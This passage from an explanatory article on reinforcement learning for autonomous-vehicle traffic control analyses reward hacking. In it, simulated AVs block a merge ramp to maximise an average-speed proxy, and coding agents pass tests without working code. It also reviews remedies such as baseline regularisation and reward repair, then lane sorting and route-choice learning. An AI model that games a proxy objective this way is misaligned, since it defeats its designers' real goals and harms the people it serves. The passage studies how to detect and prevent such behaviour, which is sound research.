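Pan and colleagues do not specify how either reward treats vehicles that are waiting to enter. If the proxy leaves them out, the simulator hides the growing queue from the policy, and the blocked merge is partly a simulator artefact. If the true reward leaves them out as well, the measured harm is too small.

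The flawed objective is still the main cause. Blocking the ramp increases the reward while the queue is short, however the cars are counted. Changing only the reward was enough to remove the behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on commute time instead, in the same simulator, and it did better than simulated human driving. It could not have done so with a blocked ramp.

Another task in the study by Pan and colleagues gives a clearer example of an artefact. Some policies for an Atari game, rewarded for staying alive without shooting, exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

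### Three kinds of misspecified reward

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly, for example by penalising acceleration, a stand-in for carbon emissions, too little. An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time to measure congestion. A *scope* misspecification measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

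The researchers tested four proxy objectives in traffic, including at least one of each kind. In every case, the true objective was to keep commutes short and accelerations low.

| Proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
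| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The harmless case fits the ring experiments, where Yan and colleagues dropped the acceleration penalty altogether and the AV performed about as well. Jerky driving tends to create waves that lengthen everyone's journey, so rewarding short commutes also encourages smooth driving, and setting the penalty's weight wrong in this case has little effect on performance.

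That result is in some doubt, though. For a benchmark of anomaly detectors, Pan and colleagues labelled their policies as acceptable or problematic. In the two sets trained with misweighted traffic rewards, they labelled 7 of 10 policies problematic on the merge and 9 of 12 on a bottleneck. The paper does not specify which of the two proxies each set used. Both may use the lane-change proxy, or the labels, which compare policies with one another, may be stricter than the verdict in the table.

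The lane-change case is harder to interpret. The paper reports that the true reward fell suddenly, but it does not describe what the cars did. It also states that the policy controls only acceleration, so the policy could not have directly made an AV weave. SUMO might have changed the AV's lane when the surrounding traffic made another lane preferable, and the policy could have influenced this through the AV's speed. Alternatively, the paper's description of the actions may be incomplete. Either way, the case is evidence that a small weighting error can do harm, but it can't be used as an example of a particular driving behaviour.

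The paper doesn't describe the driving under the scope proxy either. A policy could score well on that proxy by keeping slow traffic outside the measured stretch, much like the city in the example.

### A sudden change with network size

Pan and colleagues varied the ability of their policies by changing the width and depth of the networks. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. When the proxy was average speed, the true reward dropped at a threshold in network size. AVs merged when their networks were below that size and stopped when they were above it. The researchers call such a sudden change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, and found phase transitions in four of their nine cases.

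The well-behaved networks could be tiny. The trusted example for this proxy was a policy with a single hidden layer of four units. Seven of the 23 policies in this part of the benchmark were problematic.

Even a small network can represent the bad behaviour, since a policy that always brakes would block the ramp and needs no hidden units. The difference between small and large networks must therefore lie in the policies that training produces.

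The change may be abrupt because of how merging affects traffic. An AV that slows down a little on the ramp joins the motorway at a lower speed, so the drivers behind it have to brake harder and the average speed falls. The average rises above its old value only when the AV slows so much that it never joins. Merging well and not merging at all would then be two separate peaks in average speed, with bad merging between them, and training that improves a policy in small steps could stay at the first. This does not explain why larger networks reach the second peak more often. Pan and colleagues define "optimization power" as the effective range of policies that an agent can search, which describes the pattern but does not explain it either.

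A designer who tests small networks and extrapolates will therefore get no warning. At several successive sizes, the cars merge cooperatively and average speed rises slightly each time, but at the next size a car blocks the ramp.

### Finer control did not help either

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network is not always more capable, so they also varied other things. In the traffic experiments, they kept the network fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. A large step gives the policy only crude control, so it may have to accelerate hard, brake hard or do neither. As the step got smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell.

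This supports their argument only in part. If finer control had made the policy better at exploiting the proxy, the proxy reward should have gone up. Instead, the policy apparently used its extra precision to reach a similar proxy reward in a way that was worse for travellers. This is also a different kind of evidence from the blocked merge, because an AV needs little fine control to stand still.

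In the Atari game, longer training improved the true reward at first, then reduced it. In the simulated pandemic, more accurate information about infections slightly reduced the true reward. The pattern therefore extends beyond network size, but the researchers tested training length and information accuracy in only one task each.

### When the proxy and the true objective disagree

A natural defence against reward hacking is to check beforehand that the proxy correlates with the true objective. Pan and colleagues did this for policies at two stages, one from the first 1 per cent of training and one at its best proxy score, using 30 simulated runs for each. In most cases the correlation was positive, and often strong, but reward hacking happened anyway. The only negative correlation was for average speed on the merge, where runs with faster traffic tended to have longer commutes.

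Laidlaw and colleagues found that, under human-like driving, higher speeds clearly correlated with shorter commutes. The designers could therefore have missed the conflict between the two goals that appears in the blocked merge.

Both results can be correct, because a correlation depends on which situations it covers. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, and in the situations they do get into, faster traffic means shorter journeys. A city that checked the proxy against records of ordinary traffic would therefore find nothing wrong with it. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by policies that were still learning or had already learned to exploit the reward. If those runs differed mainly in how many AVs failed to merge, the runs with the fastest traffic would also have had the longest commutes.

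### Measuring reward hacking against a baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a baseline policy, which here imitates IDM drivers. A proxy counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the baseline produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained to maximise such a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline.

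The first condition excludes rewards that were never plausible stand-ins for the goal. A car rewarded for making journeys longer would produce long journeys, but nobody would call that hacking. The second condition sets a threshold for how bad the outcome must be. Average speed on the merge meets both because it correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic, and maximising it leaves people worse off than if AVs drove like humans.

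An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues, required proxies that no policy could exploit, but they found that only the true reward, up to scaling, qualifies. The newer definition is much more usable, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. Suppose that simulated humans merge so badly that a jam forms, and an AV policy strands two people on the ramp but clears the jam for everyone else. If the average commute improves, the policy is not reward hacking under this definition.

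### Keeping the policy close to human driving

The definition also suggests a remedy. If the proxy is trustworthy in situations that the baseline reaches, the policy should maximise the proxy without straying far from those situations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise

$$J(\pi,\text{proxy}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are how often the policy and the baseline encounter each situation and take each action. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far apart these frequencies are, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the baseline. The penalty weakens as the proxy's correlation with the true reward increases, and disappears when the correlation is perfect.

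Suppose, as an invented example, that a car under human-like driving stands still on the ramp 0.1 per cent of the time. If a policy doubles this to 0.2 per cent, the square root in the formula rises from zero to about 0.03, so an AV can wait briefly for a gap with almost no penalty. If the policy stands still half the time, the square root rises to almost 16. With a correlation of 0.5, the policy would have to raise its average proxy reward by nearly 14 standard deviations to make standing still that often worthwhile.

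Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, when both rewards are on comparable scales, a policy's improvement in true reward over the baseline is at least a fixed multiple of the difference between its improvement in proxy reward and this penalty. If the proxy improvement exceeds the penalty, the policy must be better than the baseline.

Their results for the merge are below. The true reward is negative because it penalises commute time. Each figure is the median of five training runs, except for the baseline, which needed no reward.

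| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Average speed, no restriction | −57.38 |
| Human-like baseline | −2.28 |
| Average speed, actions kept close to the baseline | −1.29 |
| Average speed, situations and actions kept close to the baseline | −1.15 |
| Commute time | −0.93 |

Maximising average speed without restriction scored 25 times worse than driving like a human. The exact ratio means little because a stuck car's delay grows until the simulation ends, so a longer run would give a larger ratio. With the restriction, training on the same flawed proxy produced a policy that beat the baseline and closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a policy trained on commute time.

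In traffic, restricting only the actions worked nearly as well as the full method. Stopping permanently on the ramp requires an action that is unusual in itself, so a penalty on unusual actions can discourage it. The same restriction did not improve on the baseline in the pandemic task or the insulin-dosing task, where small changes in each decision added up to a very different outcome.

The figures come from favourable conditions, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for each method and reported the one that did best on the true reward. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who could measure the true reward during training would not need a proxy. They also found that the trained policies still visited some situations that the baseline never reached, where the proof no longer applies. The method uses a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is,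 and that network had not been trained enough. Training it for longer reduced the problem.

Liu and colleagues train policies against the worst reward still consistent with the assumed correlation, rather than relying on one proxy. In traffic, their main method had a higher average reward and less variation than the original across a wide range of possible true rewards.

### Repairing the reward instead

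Staying close to a baseline works only if the baseline is reasonably good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the same merge with a weaker baseline, learned from only a few examples of IDM driving. The AVs again blocked the ramp when trained on average speed alone. With a weak baseline, a strong penalty for departing from it keeps the policy's driving mediocre, while a small penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy again.

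Their alternative is to correct the reward itself, in four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its runs with runs by the baseline.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Learn a correction that mostly lowers the reward for what happened in the rejected runs, then start again.

In the merge scenario, a run with a blocked ramp would rank below one in which human-like cars join the motorway, and the correction would reduce the reward for standing on the ramp. The baseline only has to provide a useful contrast, not drive well, and a randomly initialised one also worked.

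The policies trained on repaired rewards outperformed the baseline in every task. The evidence is weakest in traffic, the only task where the method never had a statistically significant lead over all the alternatives. The researchers also generated the answers in step 3 from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of collecting them from people. A human judge watching a video of fast motorway traffic might overlook one parked car on the ramp.

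A designer who already suspects the problem can write a better proxy by hand. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes a merging controller whose reward includes separate average speeds for the motorway and the merging lane, plus a penalty for time spent below a minimum speed. If the two averages have equal weight, a few cars on the ramp count as much as all the cars on the motorway. In the invented example, the averages would then add up to 40 when everyone merges at 20 m/s but only 25 when the ramp is blocked, even before the penalty.

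*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested whether language models can write a reward from a description, without running the simulator. One of its two target rewards for traffic was average speed, the original proxy. Given a detailed description of that target, a language model wrote a reward that ranked 500 simulated runs in the same order as the target did, a perfect score of 1.00. When the target also included safe distances, the score fell to 0.17. The perfect score means that the model reproduced the objective that led AVs to block the ramp, so a reward can match its specification even when the specification is wrong.

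### Has the size effect held up?

The blocked merge has been easy to reproduce, but no one has tested the threshold in network size to a comparable degree. Laidlaw and colleagues used one network for traffic, with four layers of 512 units, and it blocked the ramp. This agrees with the original finding that large networks block the ramp, but doesn't show what small ones do. They also adjusted their training settings to ensure that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, so their result doesn't show how often it would happen by default. The later papers on this road compare rewards and training methods rather than network sizes.

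Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to a new test of their repaired traffic reward when they trained policies on it for longer than they had while repairing it. Performance stayed the same or improved, whereas in the insulin task longer training eventually made the policy worse.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to satisfy a weak automatic grader on medical questions. Stronger graders rejected a growing proportion of the points the weak grader newly awarded, and this proportion grew at a similar rate at all three sizes. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that reward hacking among coding agents became less severe, but did not disappear, as the models became more capable. It was worse on longer programs, which have more places where code can pass the tests without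 working properly.

These experiments differ from the one on the ramp because a more capable coding agent may be able to finish the job honestly, so it has less to gain from a shortcut. Skill can't remove the conflict on the merge, because even a perfect merge takes up space on the motorway. If a blocked ramp gives the highest average speed, a better optimiser is more likely to find it. The exact threshold that Pan and colleagues found probably depends on their networks and training method, but a designer who keeps average speed as the reward can't count on staying below it.

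## Self-interested cars that sort themselves into lanes

The AVs that blocked the ramp were rewarded for every car's speed, and the convoys on the ring road also came from a shared reward. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) instead studies AVs that learned to choose lanes while being rewarded only for their own speed. It reports that these AVs and human-driven cars drifted into different lanes, and that the road carried more traffic.

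Chen and colleagues call this collective rationality, meaning that drivers who pursue their own interests end up cooperating as groups. Self-interest can also slow everyone down, as when drivers choose routes selfishly, so it matters why it helped here. They argue that it helped because AVs follow other AVs more closely than they follow human drivers, so lining up together frees road space that both groups can use. The simulation supports much of this, but the evidence that both groups went faster is weak.

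### Bargaining over the width of the road

The prediction came from *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2022), which models traffic as a game between two players, one representing all human-driven cars and the other all AVs. Each player bids for a share of the road's width, aiming to maximise the speed of its own cars. If the two shares add up to no more than the full width, each group gets its own lanes; otherwise, the groups stay mixed and all cars travel at the same speed.

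A group will only accept separate lanes that let it travel at least as fast as it would in mixed traffic. The share of the road it needs for this is its minimum road share:

$$p_i = \frac{\rho_i}{k_i}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the number of the group's vehicles per kilometre of lane, averaged over the whole road, and $k_i$ is the density at which the group, driving by itself, would travel at the mixed speed. The cooperation surplus is the part of the road left over once both groups have their minimum:

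$$s = 1 - p_1 - p_2$$

When $s$ is positive, the groups can divide the leftover road, so each has more room than it needs to match the mixed speed and both can go faster. When $s$ is negative, separate lanes would make at least one group slower.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues assume that a human driver keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds behind any car, while an AV keeps 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven car and 1 second behind another AV. Suppose ten human-driven cars and ten AVs, all of negligible length, share a ring road at 20 m/s. If they are randomly mixed, about half of the AVs follow a human driver and half follow another AV.

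| | Lane length needed when mixed | Lane length needed when separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human-driven cars | 10 × 30 = 300 m | 10 × 30 = 300 m |
| Ten AVs | 5 × 25 + 5 × 20 = 225 m | 10 × 20 = 200 m |
| Total | 525 m | 500 m |

If the road has 525 metres of lane, the minimum shares are 300/525 = 0.571 for the human-driven cars and 200/525 = 0.381 for the AVs. The surplus is 0.048, or 25 metres of lane. If each group gets half of the surplus, the human-driven cars can speed up to 20.8 m/s and the AVs to 21.3 m/s.

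The human drivers benefit even though their own gaps have not changed. All of the saving comes from the five AVs that used to follow a human driver and now follow an AV.

### A surplus does not guarantee a deal

Mixed traffic can persist even when both groups would be better off apart. If both bid for the whole road, neither can produce a deal by lowering its own bid unless it gives up the road entirely. Neither gains by changing its bid alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. When there is a surplus, the game therefore has both mixed and separate equilibria, but only the separate ones are Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. Li and colleagues propose a speed policy that would guarantee an efficient outcome.

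Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, tried the bargaining step with language models. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, represented the two groups and had up to five rounds to claim shares that fitted on the road. When the prompts told both to get as much road as possible, they agreed in only 43 of 135 trials, and in one of 15 when the groups had equal densities. When the prompts told both to be fair, they agreed in 99 per cent of trials, but in about a quarter they left too much road unclaimed for the result to count as efficient.

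The experiment illustrates how hard it can be to reach a deal, but it has little bearing on driving. Zhou and colleagues removed the link between road share and speed, so their bargainers were not dividing a surplus. Real drivers also choose lanes individually rather than bargaining as a group, so any division of the road has to come from thousands of separate choices.

### What each AV saw and learned

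To test whether such choices could lead to separate lanes, Chen and colleagues simulated a 1,000-metre ring road with three lanes in SUMO. Their 12 scenarios combined densities of 25, 40, 55 and 70 vehicles per mile in each lane (about 15 to 43 per kilometre) with AV shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent, for a total of 47 to 130 cars on the road. They left out fully congested traffic, where the bargaining model predicts that mixing is usually the best outcome.

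The AVs learned only when to change lane. The IDM controlled acceleration for every car, and SUMO's standard lane-changing model chose lanes for the human drivers. An AV observed its own position, speed and lane. For each vehicle within 100 metres, it also observed the position, speed and lane, and whether the vehicle was an AV. It could move left, move right or stay where it was. Its reward was

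$$r = w_1 \times \text{own speed} - w_2 \times \text{lane change}$$

where the last term is 1 if the AV changes lane and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues trained the policies with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total reward each action will eventually bring and the AV takes the action with the highest estimate. The share of actions chosen at random fell from 100 to 1 per cent during training. They trained for 2,000 runs in each scenario and saw little further improvement after about 1,500. They then tested each policy in ten runs with new random starts.

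The conference abstract *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that the AVs had no common reward and made no payments to one another. But they all used the same network, as if one company had made them, so when the network learned to hold a lane, every AV started doing so at once. Chen and colleagues leave the case of several manufacturers with different policies to future work.

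### How much the cars sorted themselves

In a run with 40 vehicles per mile per lane and 75 per cent AVs, the cars began evenly mixed. After about six minutes, AVs were starting to settle in the left and middle lanes, and more of the human drivers had moved to the right. By the end of the 20-minute run, the two groups were mostly in separate lanes, although they still shared the middle lane, where the AVs travelled in platoons.

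A mix of 75 per cent AVs suits a three-lane road unusually well because, with the assumed time gaps, the AVs need exactly twice as much road as the human drivers, so they can take two lanes and leave one. With equal numbers of each, the human drivers would need 1.8 lanes, so the groups would have to share a lane even if they sorted themselves perfectly.

To measure sorting in all 12 scenarios, Chen and colleagues combined two quantities. The first is the share of AVs that travel in a platoon behind another AV. If 12 of 20 AVs form three platoons, nine of them are followers and the score is 0.45. The second is the Hellinger distance, which compares where the two groups are on the road. They divided the ring into 30 cells, ten along each lane, and calculated

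$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{cells}}\left(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{h}\right)^2}$$

where $a$ is the fraction of all AVs in a cell and $h$ the fraction of all human-driven cars. $H$ is 0 if both groups are spread over the road in the same way and 1 if they never share a cell. The combined measure is $H$ plus half the platoon score.

Each cell holds so few cars that $H$ is well above zero even in random traffic, so the useful figure is its difference from a baseline. In the baseline, SUMO's standard model chose lanes for the AVs as well. The AVs still followed one another at the same short gaps, so the comparison isolates the effect of the learned lane choices.

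The sorting measure was generally higher than in the baseline and tended to rise during the run, except on the emptiest road with the fewest AVs, where cars had enough room to drive freely without sorting. Sorting also tended to be stronger where the bargaining model predicted a larger surplus, with a correlation of 0.53. However, sorting and the predicted surplus were both larger in denser traffic, so density could account for some of that correlation.

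### Did both groups go faster?

Chen and colleagues count a scenario as a success if neither group is slower than in the baseline, within a tolerance. For all 12 scenarios to pass, the tolerance has to be 4 per cent, which allows a group to lose up to 1.5 mph. The human drivers meet the criterion in every scenario with a tolerance of 1 per cent, so the larger losses were among the AVs, even though they were the only cars trained to go faster.

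Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to irregularities that the learned control introduces on a closed ring, and consider them acceptable. But a 4 per cent loss is about as large as the effect they are looking for. Calculated as in the worked example, the surplus is 3.3 per cent of the road with 25 per cent AVs, 4.8 per cent with 50 per cent and 4.0 per cent with 75 per cent. A test that disregards a loss of that size can't show that both groups gained. The penalty for changing lanes may explain some of the AVs' losses, since an AV could earn more reward by staying in a slightly slower lane.

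There is better evidence that the road as a whole carried more traffic. The table compares the measured increase in maximum flow with a rough estimate of the increase from perfect sorting. The estimate assumes a speed of 20 m/s and allows each car 7 metres for its length and standstill distance.

| AV share | Calculated gain from perfect sorting | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55 vehicles per hour per lane | 90 |
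| 50% | 85 | 130 |
| 75% | 75 | 98 |

The gain is largest with equal numbers in both columns, as the short-gap explanation predicts. But the measured gains are higher than even perfect sorting should allow, and the cars sorted imperfectly. Maximum flow depends on a few extreme readings, which may have exaggerated the gain. Some of the gain may also come from fewer lane changes rather than shorter gaps, since the trained AVs changed lane less often than in the baseline and each lane change disturbs two lanes.

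Chen and colleagues also estimated that human drivers received 65 per cent of the surplus. They suggest that AV passengers have less need of extra speed because they can already work or relax. The simulated AVs have no passengers, and their reward covers only speed and lane changes, so this can't be the cause of the uneven split.

Lane choice is a simpler explanation. In the worked example, both groups travel at 21 m/s if the human drivers get 60 per cent of the surplus. At any other split, one group's lanes are faster, and drivers in the slower lanes have a reason to move. The estimate of 65 per cent is close to 60 but very uncertain, because the fitted model's speeds were off by about 3 on average, apparently in mph, and the whole surplus is worth only about 2 mph.

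### Why would an AV join other AVs?

The bargaining model treats each group as a single player, so it does not explain why an individual car would help its group. Chen and colleagues propose a feedback loop:

1. The lane-change penalty makes AVs stay in their lanes, which makes it easier for other cars to change lane.
2. The speed reward draws AVs into preferred lanes, where they form platoons.
3. Human drivers respond by changing lane more often in search of a faster one.
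4. The AVs adjust to the new arrangement, and the cycle repeats.

The lane-change counts are consistent with this. AVs changed lanes less than in the baseline, and human drivers changed lanes more. The sorting therefore came partly from SUMO's rules for human drivers, and a different lane-changing model might produce less of it.

The search for a faster lane can't fully explain the sorting. If AVs pack closely into the left lane and it speeds up, human drivers have just as much reason to move there as AVs do.

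The time gaps also give AVs a small incentive to follow other AVs. At 20 m/s, an AV that moves from behind a human driver to behind another AV can close up by 5 metres, which briefly lets it go faster. A human driver gains nothing by choosing one leader over another. The AV's observation includes the type of every nearby vehicle, so its policy could have learned this preference, but nobody has checked whether it did.

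Top speed may also matter. Chen and colleagues gave each AV a top speed between 21 and 30 m/s, and each human-driven car one between 17.5 and 25 m/s. Fast cars tend to avoid lanes with slow cars in them, regardless of the gaps they keep. The baseline used the same top speeds, but the learned policy may have been better at exploiting the differences in speed.

It is also unclear whether the final arrangement is an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense. The researchers considered traffic to be in equilibrium when the variation in speeds and spacings stayed below set limits for 20 seconds, which tests only whether the traffic is steady. To test for a Nash equilibrium, they could hold all the other cars' policies fixed, retrain one AV and see whether it learned to go faster.

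### Without the shorter gaps

The surplus depends entirely on AVs keeping a shorter gap behind other AVs than behind human drivers. If the ten AVs in the worked example kept the same gap behind every car, however short, they would need the same length of road whether mixed or separate (200 metres at 1 second, 250 metres at 1.25 seconds). The minimum shares would then add up to exactly 1, and the surplus would be zero.

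Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed these gaps because there was too little data on real AVs. They reason that one AV can safely follow another more closely because AVs can communicate. This requires cars to exchange information and rely on it, possibly across different manufacturers. A smaller difference in gaps reduces the benefit proportionally. If AVs kept 1.125 seconds behind one another instead of 1, the surplus with equal numbers would fall from 4.8 to about 2.3 per cent.

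Other models predict far larger benefits from close following. The US Department of Transportation's *Modeling Study on Connected and Fully Automated Vehicle Platoons* (2024) summarises one in which platoons with very short time gaps raise capacity by up to 31 per cent when half the vehicles are AVs. Chen and colleagues' gain is smaller partly because their baseline already includes AVs that keep short gaps whenever they happen to follow one another.

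If AVs kept the same gap behind every car, the cars might still sort themselves into lanes, because AVs would still have higher top speeds and a penalty for changing lane. Flow might rise a little if fewer lane changes mean fewer disturbances. But separation would no longer free any road space, so under the bargaining model there is no reason to expect both groups to gain. Two more training runs would help to settle this, one with these equal gaps and one with the same top speeds for both groups.

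### Cars and trucks on Interstate 80

In *Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow* (2024), the same three researchers, Chen, Li and Zhang, looked for similar behaviour among human drivers. They analysed 45 minutes of recorded traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, treating cars and trucks as the two groups. They used the three middle lanes, which have no carpool restriction and less traffic entering or leaving.

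On this road, cars kept more than twice as much distance behind a truck as behind another car at the same speed. Trucks also followed cars more closely than they followed other trucks. The researchers suggest this is because truck drivers can see further ahead over a car. Separating cars from trucks would therefore shorten the gaps that cars leave but lengthen those that trucks leave.

The researchers measured separation indirectly, by comparing the average speeds of cars and trucks every half second with the speed the model predicts for fully mixed traffic. They counted a moment as cooperation if neither group was slower than predicted and at least one was faster. This happened 13.83 per cent of the time, with an average surplus of 0.15.

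These figures are weak evidence of sorting. If each group's speed varied independently around a correct prediction, both groups would travel faster than predicted about a quarter of the time by chance. The data also include only 39 trucks, and the curve for trucks following trucks comes from three pairs of vehicles.

The surplus also seems too large. With the gaps that Chen and colleagues estimated, their equation gives a surplus of 0.15 only if trucks make up at least 15 per cent of the vehicles, but they made up less than 2 per cent in these lanes. Unless trucks were far more common in the moments analysed, the surplus should have been closer to 0.02. The recordings do support the idea that drivers choose their gaps according to the type of vehicle ahead, which the AV simulation had to assume.

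## Route-choosing cars that fail to reach the best traffic pattern

Although selfish lane choice may have helped everyone slightly, choosing roads selfishly can slow everyone down. AVs that learn their routes can also cause congestion through the learning itself. At a simulated junction, groups of AVs often failed to find the best choice for traffic in thousands of simulated days, even though it was also the selfish choice.

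### Wardrop's equilibrium on two roads

In 1952 the transport researcher John Wardrop described the traffic pattern that selfish drivers tend towards. In Wardrop's equilibrium, no driver can reduce their travel time by switching route while the others keep theirs. This equilibrium can differ from the system optimum, which is the pattern with the lowest total travel time.

Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip every morning. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A shortcut takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The shortcut is faster as long as fewer than 1,000 drivers use it, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on it and everyone takes 20 minutes.

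With 500 drivers on each road, the short cut would take 15 minutes and the average journey would fall to 17.5 minutes. If the drivers took turns using the short cut, each would average that time, so the equilibrium is worse for everyone. But the even split does not last, because any driver on the main road can save five minutes by switching to the short cut.

That driver would also delay each of the 500 cars already on the short cut by a hundredth of a minute, or five minutes in total. This delay to others is the driver's marginal cost. A toll worth five minutes would cancel the benefit of switching and keep traffic at the optimum.

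### When every car learns at once

Suppose that both roads are short cuts of this kind. The equilibrium and the optimum are then the same, with 500 cars on each road and a journey of 15 minutes. One day, 510 cars take the left road and 490 the right, so the right road is slightly faster. If every car responds by taking the right road the next day, all 1,000 take 20 minutes while the left road is empty. The day after, they all go left. Each car chooses sensibly given the previous day's times, but the result is the worst possible.

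Learning algorithms usually change their choices more gradually, but they can still fail to reach the best pattern. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) analyses a standard method that gradually shifts probability towards the options that did well. When drivers choose between two roads and the equilibrium is optimal, enough traffic makes their choices alternate from one day to the next if the optimal split is even, and become chaotic if it is uneven. As the number of drivers grows, the average travel time approaches its worst possible value.

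Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because a policy estimates the value of each route from past journeys, made among cars that have since changed their behaviour. The other cars also try routes at random during training, which makes a good route look bad on some days.

### Twenty-two cars and a give-way sign

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) studied this on a toy network in SUMO. Each day, 22 cars choose between a short route and a slightly longer one. Cars on the short route must give way where the routes meet.

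The average journey lasts 53.1 seconds when everyone takes the short route and 65.9 seconds when everyone takes the long route. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no driver gains by switching alone. The long-route pattern is presumably an equilibrium because a driver who switched would have to wait for the stream of cars with priority.

The simulated humans first settled on the short route. The researchers then replaced one of them with an AV, and every algorithm they tried quickly learned the short route. With ten AVs learning at once, five of seven algorithms had not settled after 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. The two that succeeded, IPPO and MAPPO, took about 6,000 days. Both are versions of a method that limits how far a policy can change in one update, which may have helped.

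With the five unsuccessful algorithms, the average journey took 67 to 72 seconds, longer than in either equilibrium. Their AVs kept splitting between the two routes, so cars on the short route repeatedly had to give way. This may also explain why ten AVs learning together have trouble when a single one does not. While the others try both routes, the short route involves a lot of waiting, so the long one can look better. An AV that takes the long route then slows the short one for the rest. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five AVs.

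Settling did not guarantee a good result either. When the simulated humans could also change route, IPPO and MAPPO still settled, but traffic drifted towards the long route. Human drivers then took 74 to 78 seconds on average, and the AVs about 65.

### Adding the delay a car causes to its reward

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) later used the same junction in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, with ten AVs and 12 simulated humans who always took the short route. They checked all 1,024 combinations of AV choices and found a single equilibrium, in which every AV takes the short route. The other equilibrium disappears because the humans never move to the long route. The remaining equilibrium is also the system optimum, so selfishness cannot explain a failure to reach it on this network.

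The researchers added each AV's marginal cost to its reward and computed it by simulation:

1. Simulate the day with every car and record the travel times.
2. Remove one AV and simulate the day again, with the same routes for all the other cars and the same random seed.
3. Compare the other cars' travel times in the two runs to find the delay that the AV caused.
4. Repeat for each AV.

If $t_i$ is car $i$'s travel time and $t_i^{-j}$ is its travel time without AV $j$, the reward is

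$$r_j = -t_j - \beta\sum_{i\neq j}\tanh\left(t_i - t_i^{-j}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the marginal cost. The tanh function compresses each delay to a number between −1 and 1. On one sample day, an AV on the short route lost 21 seconds to one AV with priority and 9.6 seconds to another. Both delays count as almost exactly 1, so the formula mostly counts how many cars an AV delays, and largely ignores by how much.

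The table gives average travel times after training. UCB is a simple method that keeps an average result for each route and favours routes it has tried less often. IDQN gives each car its own network to estimate the value of each route.

| Algorithm | Selfish reward: AVs | Selfish reward: humans | With marginal cost: AVs | With marginal cost: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 s | 65.1 s | 57.9 s | 51.2 s |
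| MAPPO | 62.0 s | 64.4 s | 57.7 s | 51.1 s |
| IDQN | 64.1 s | 70.3 s | 59.2 s | 51.7 s |

The AVs saved 4 to 8 seconds each, so they achieved their selfish goal better when it was not their only training goal. Human drivers saved 13 to 19 seconds. The results were similar when the AVs counted only delays to other AVs, and when traffic varied randomly from day to day.

The marginal cost probably helps because it favours the short route more consistently than the AV's own travel time does. The short route may be slow on a given day, but an AV on the long route still makes others wait. The weight on the marginal cost, $\beta$, also matters. These experiments used a $\beta$ of 200, so an AV loses nearly 200 points for delaying one car by a few seconds, compared with about 60 for its whole journey. With a weight of only 0.3, IDQN did not reach the optimum.

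Part of the improvement could come from the larger scale of the rewards. UCB, for example, explores less when the differences between rewards are large compared with its bonus for untried routes. Training selfish AVs on their travel time multiplied by 200 would test this.

Psarou and colleagues also argue that the new reward leaves the equilibrium unchanged. In their proof, they assume that a route change that helps the AV also helps everyone else. That is true at this junction but not in the example with the main road and the short cut, where a marginal-cost reward is useful because it moves the equilibrium.

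### Ten AVs in Saint-Arnoult

The researchers then tried the method on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a small French town, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ. Ten of 111 travellers used AVs, which chose among three routes and trained with UCB for 300 days. The weight $\beta$ was 0.3.

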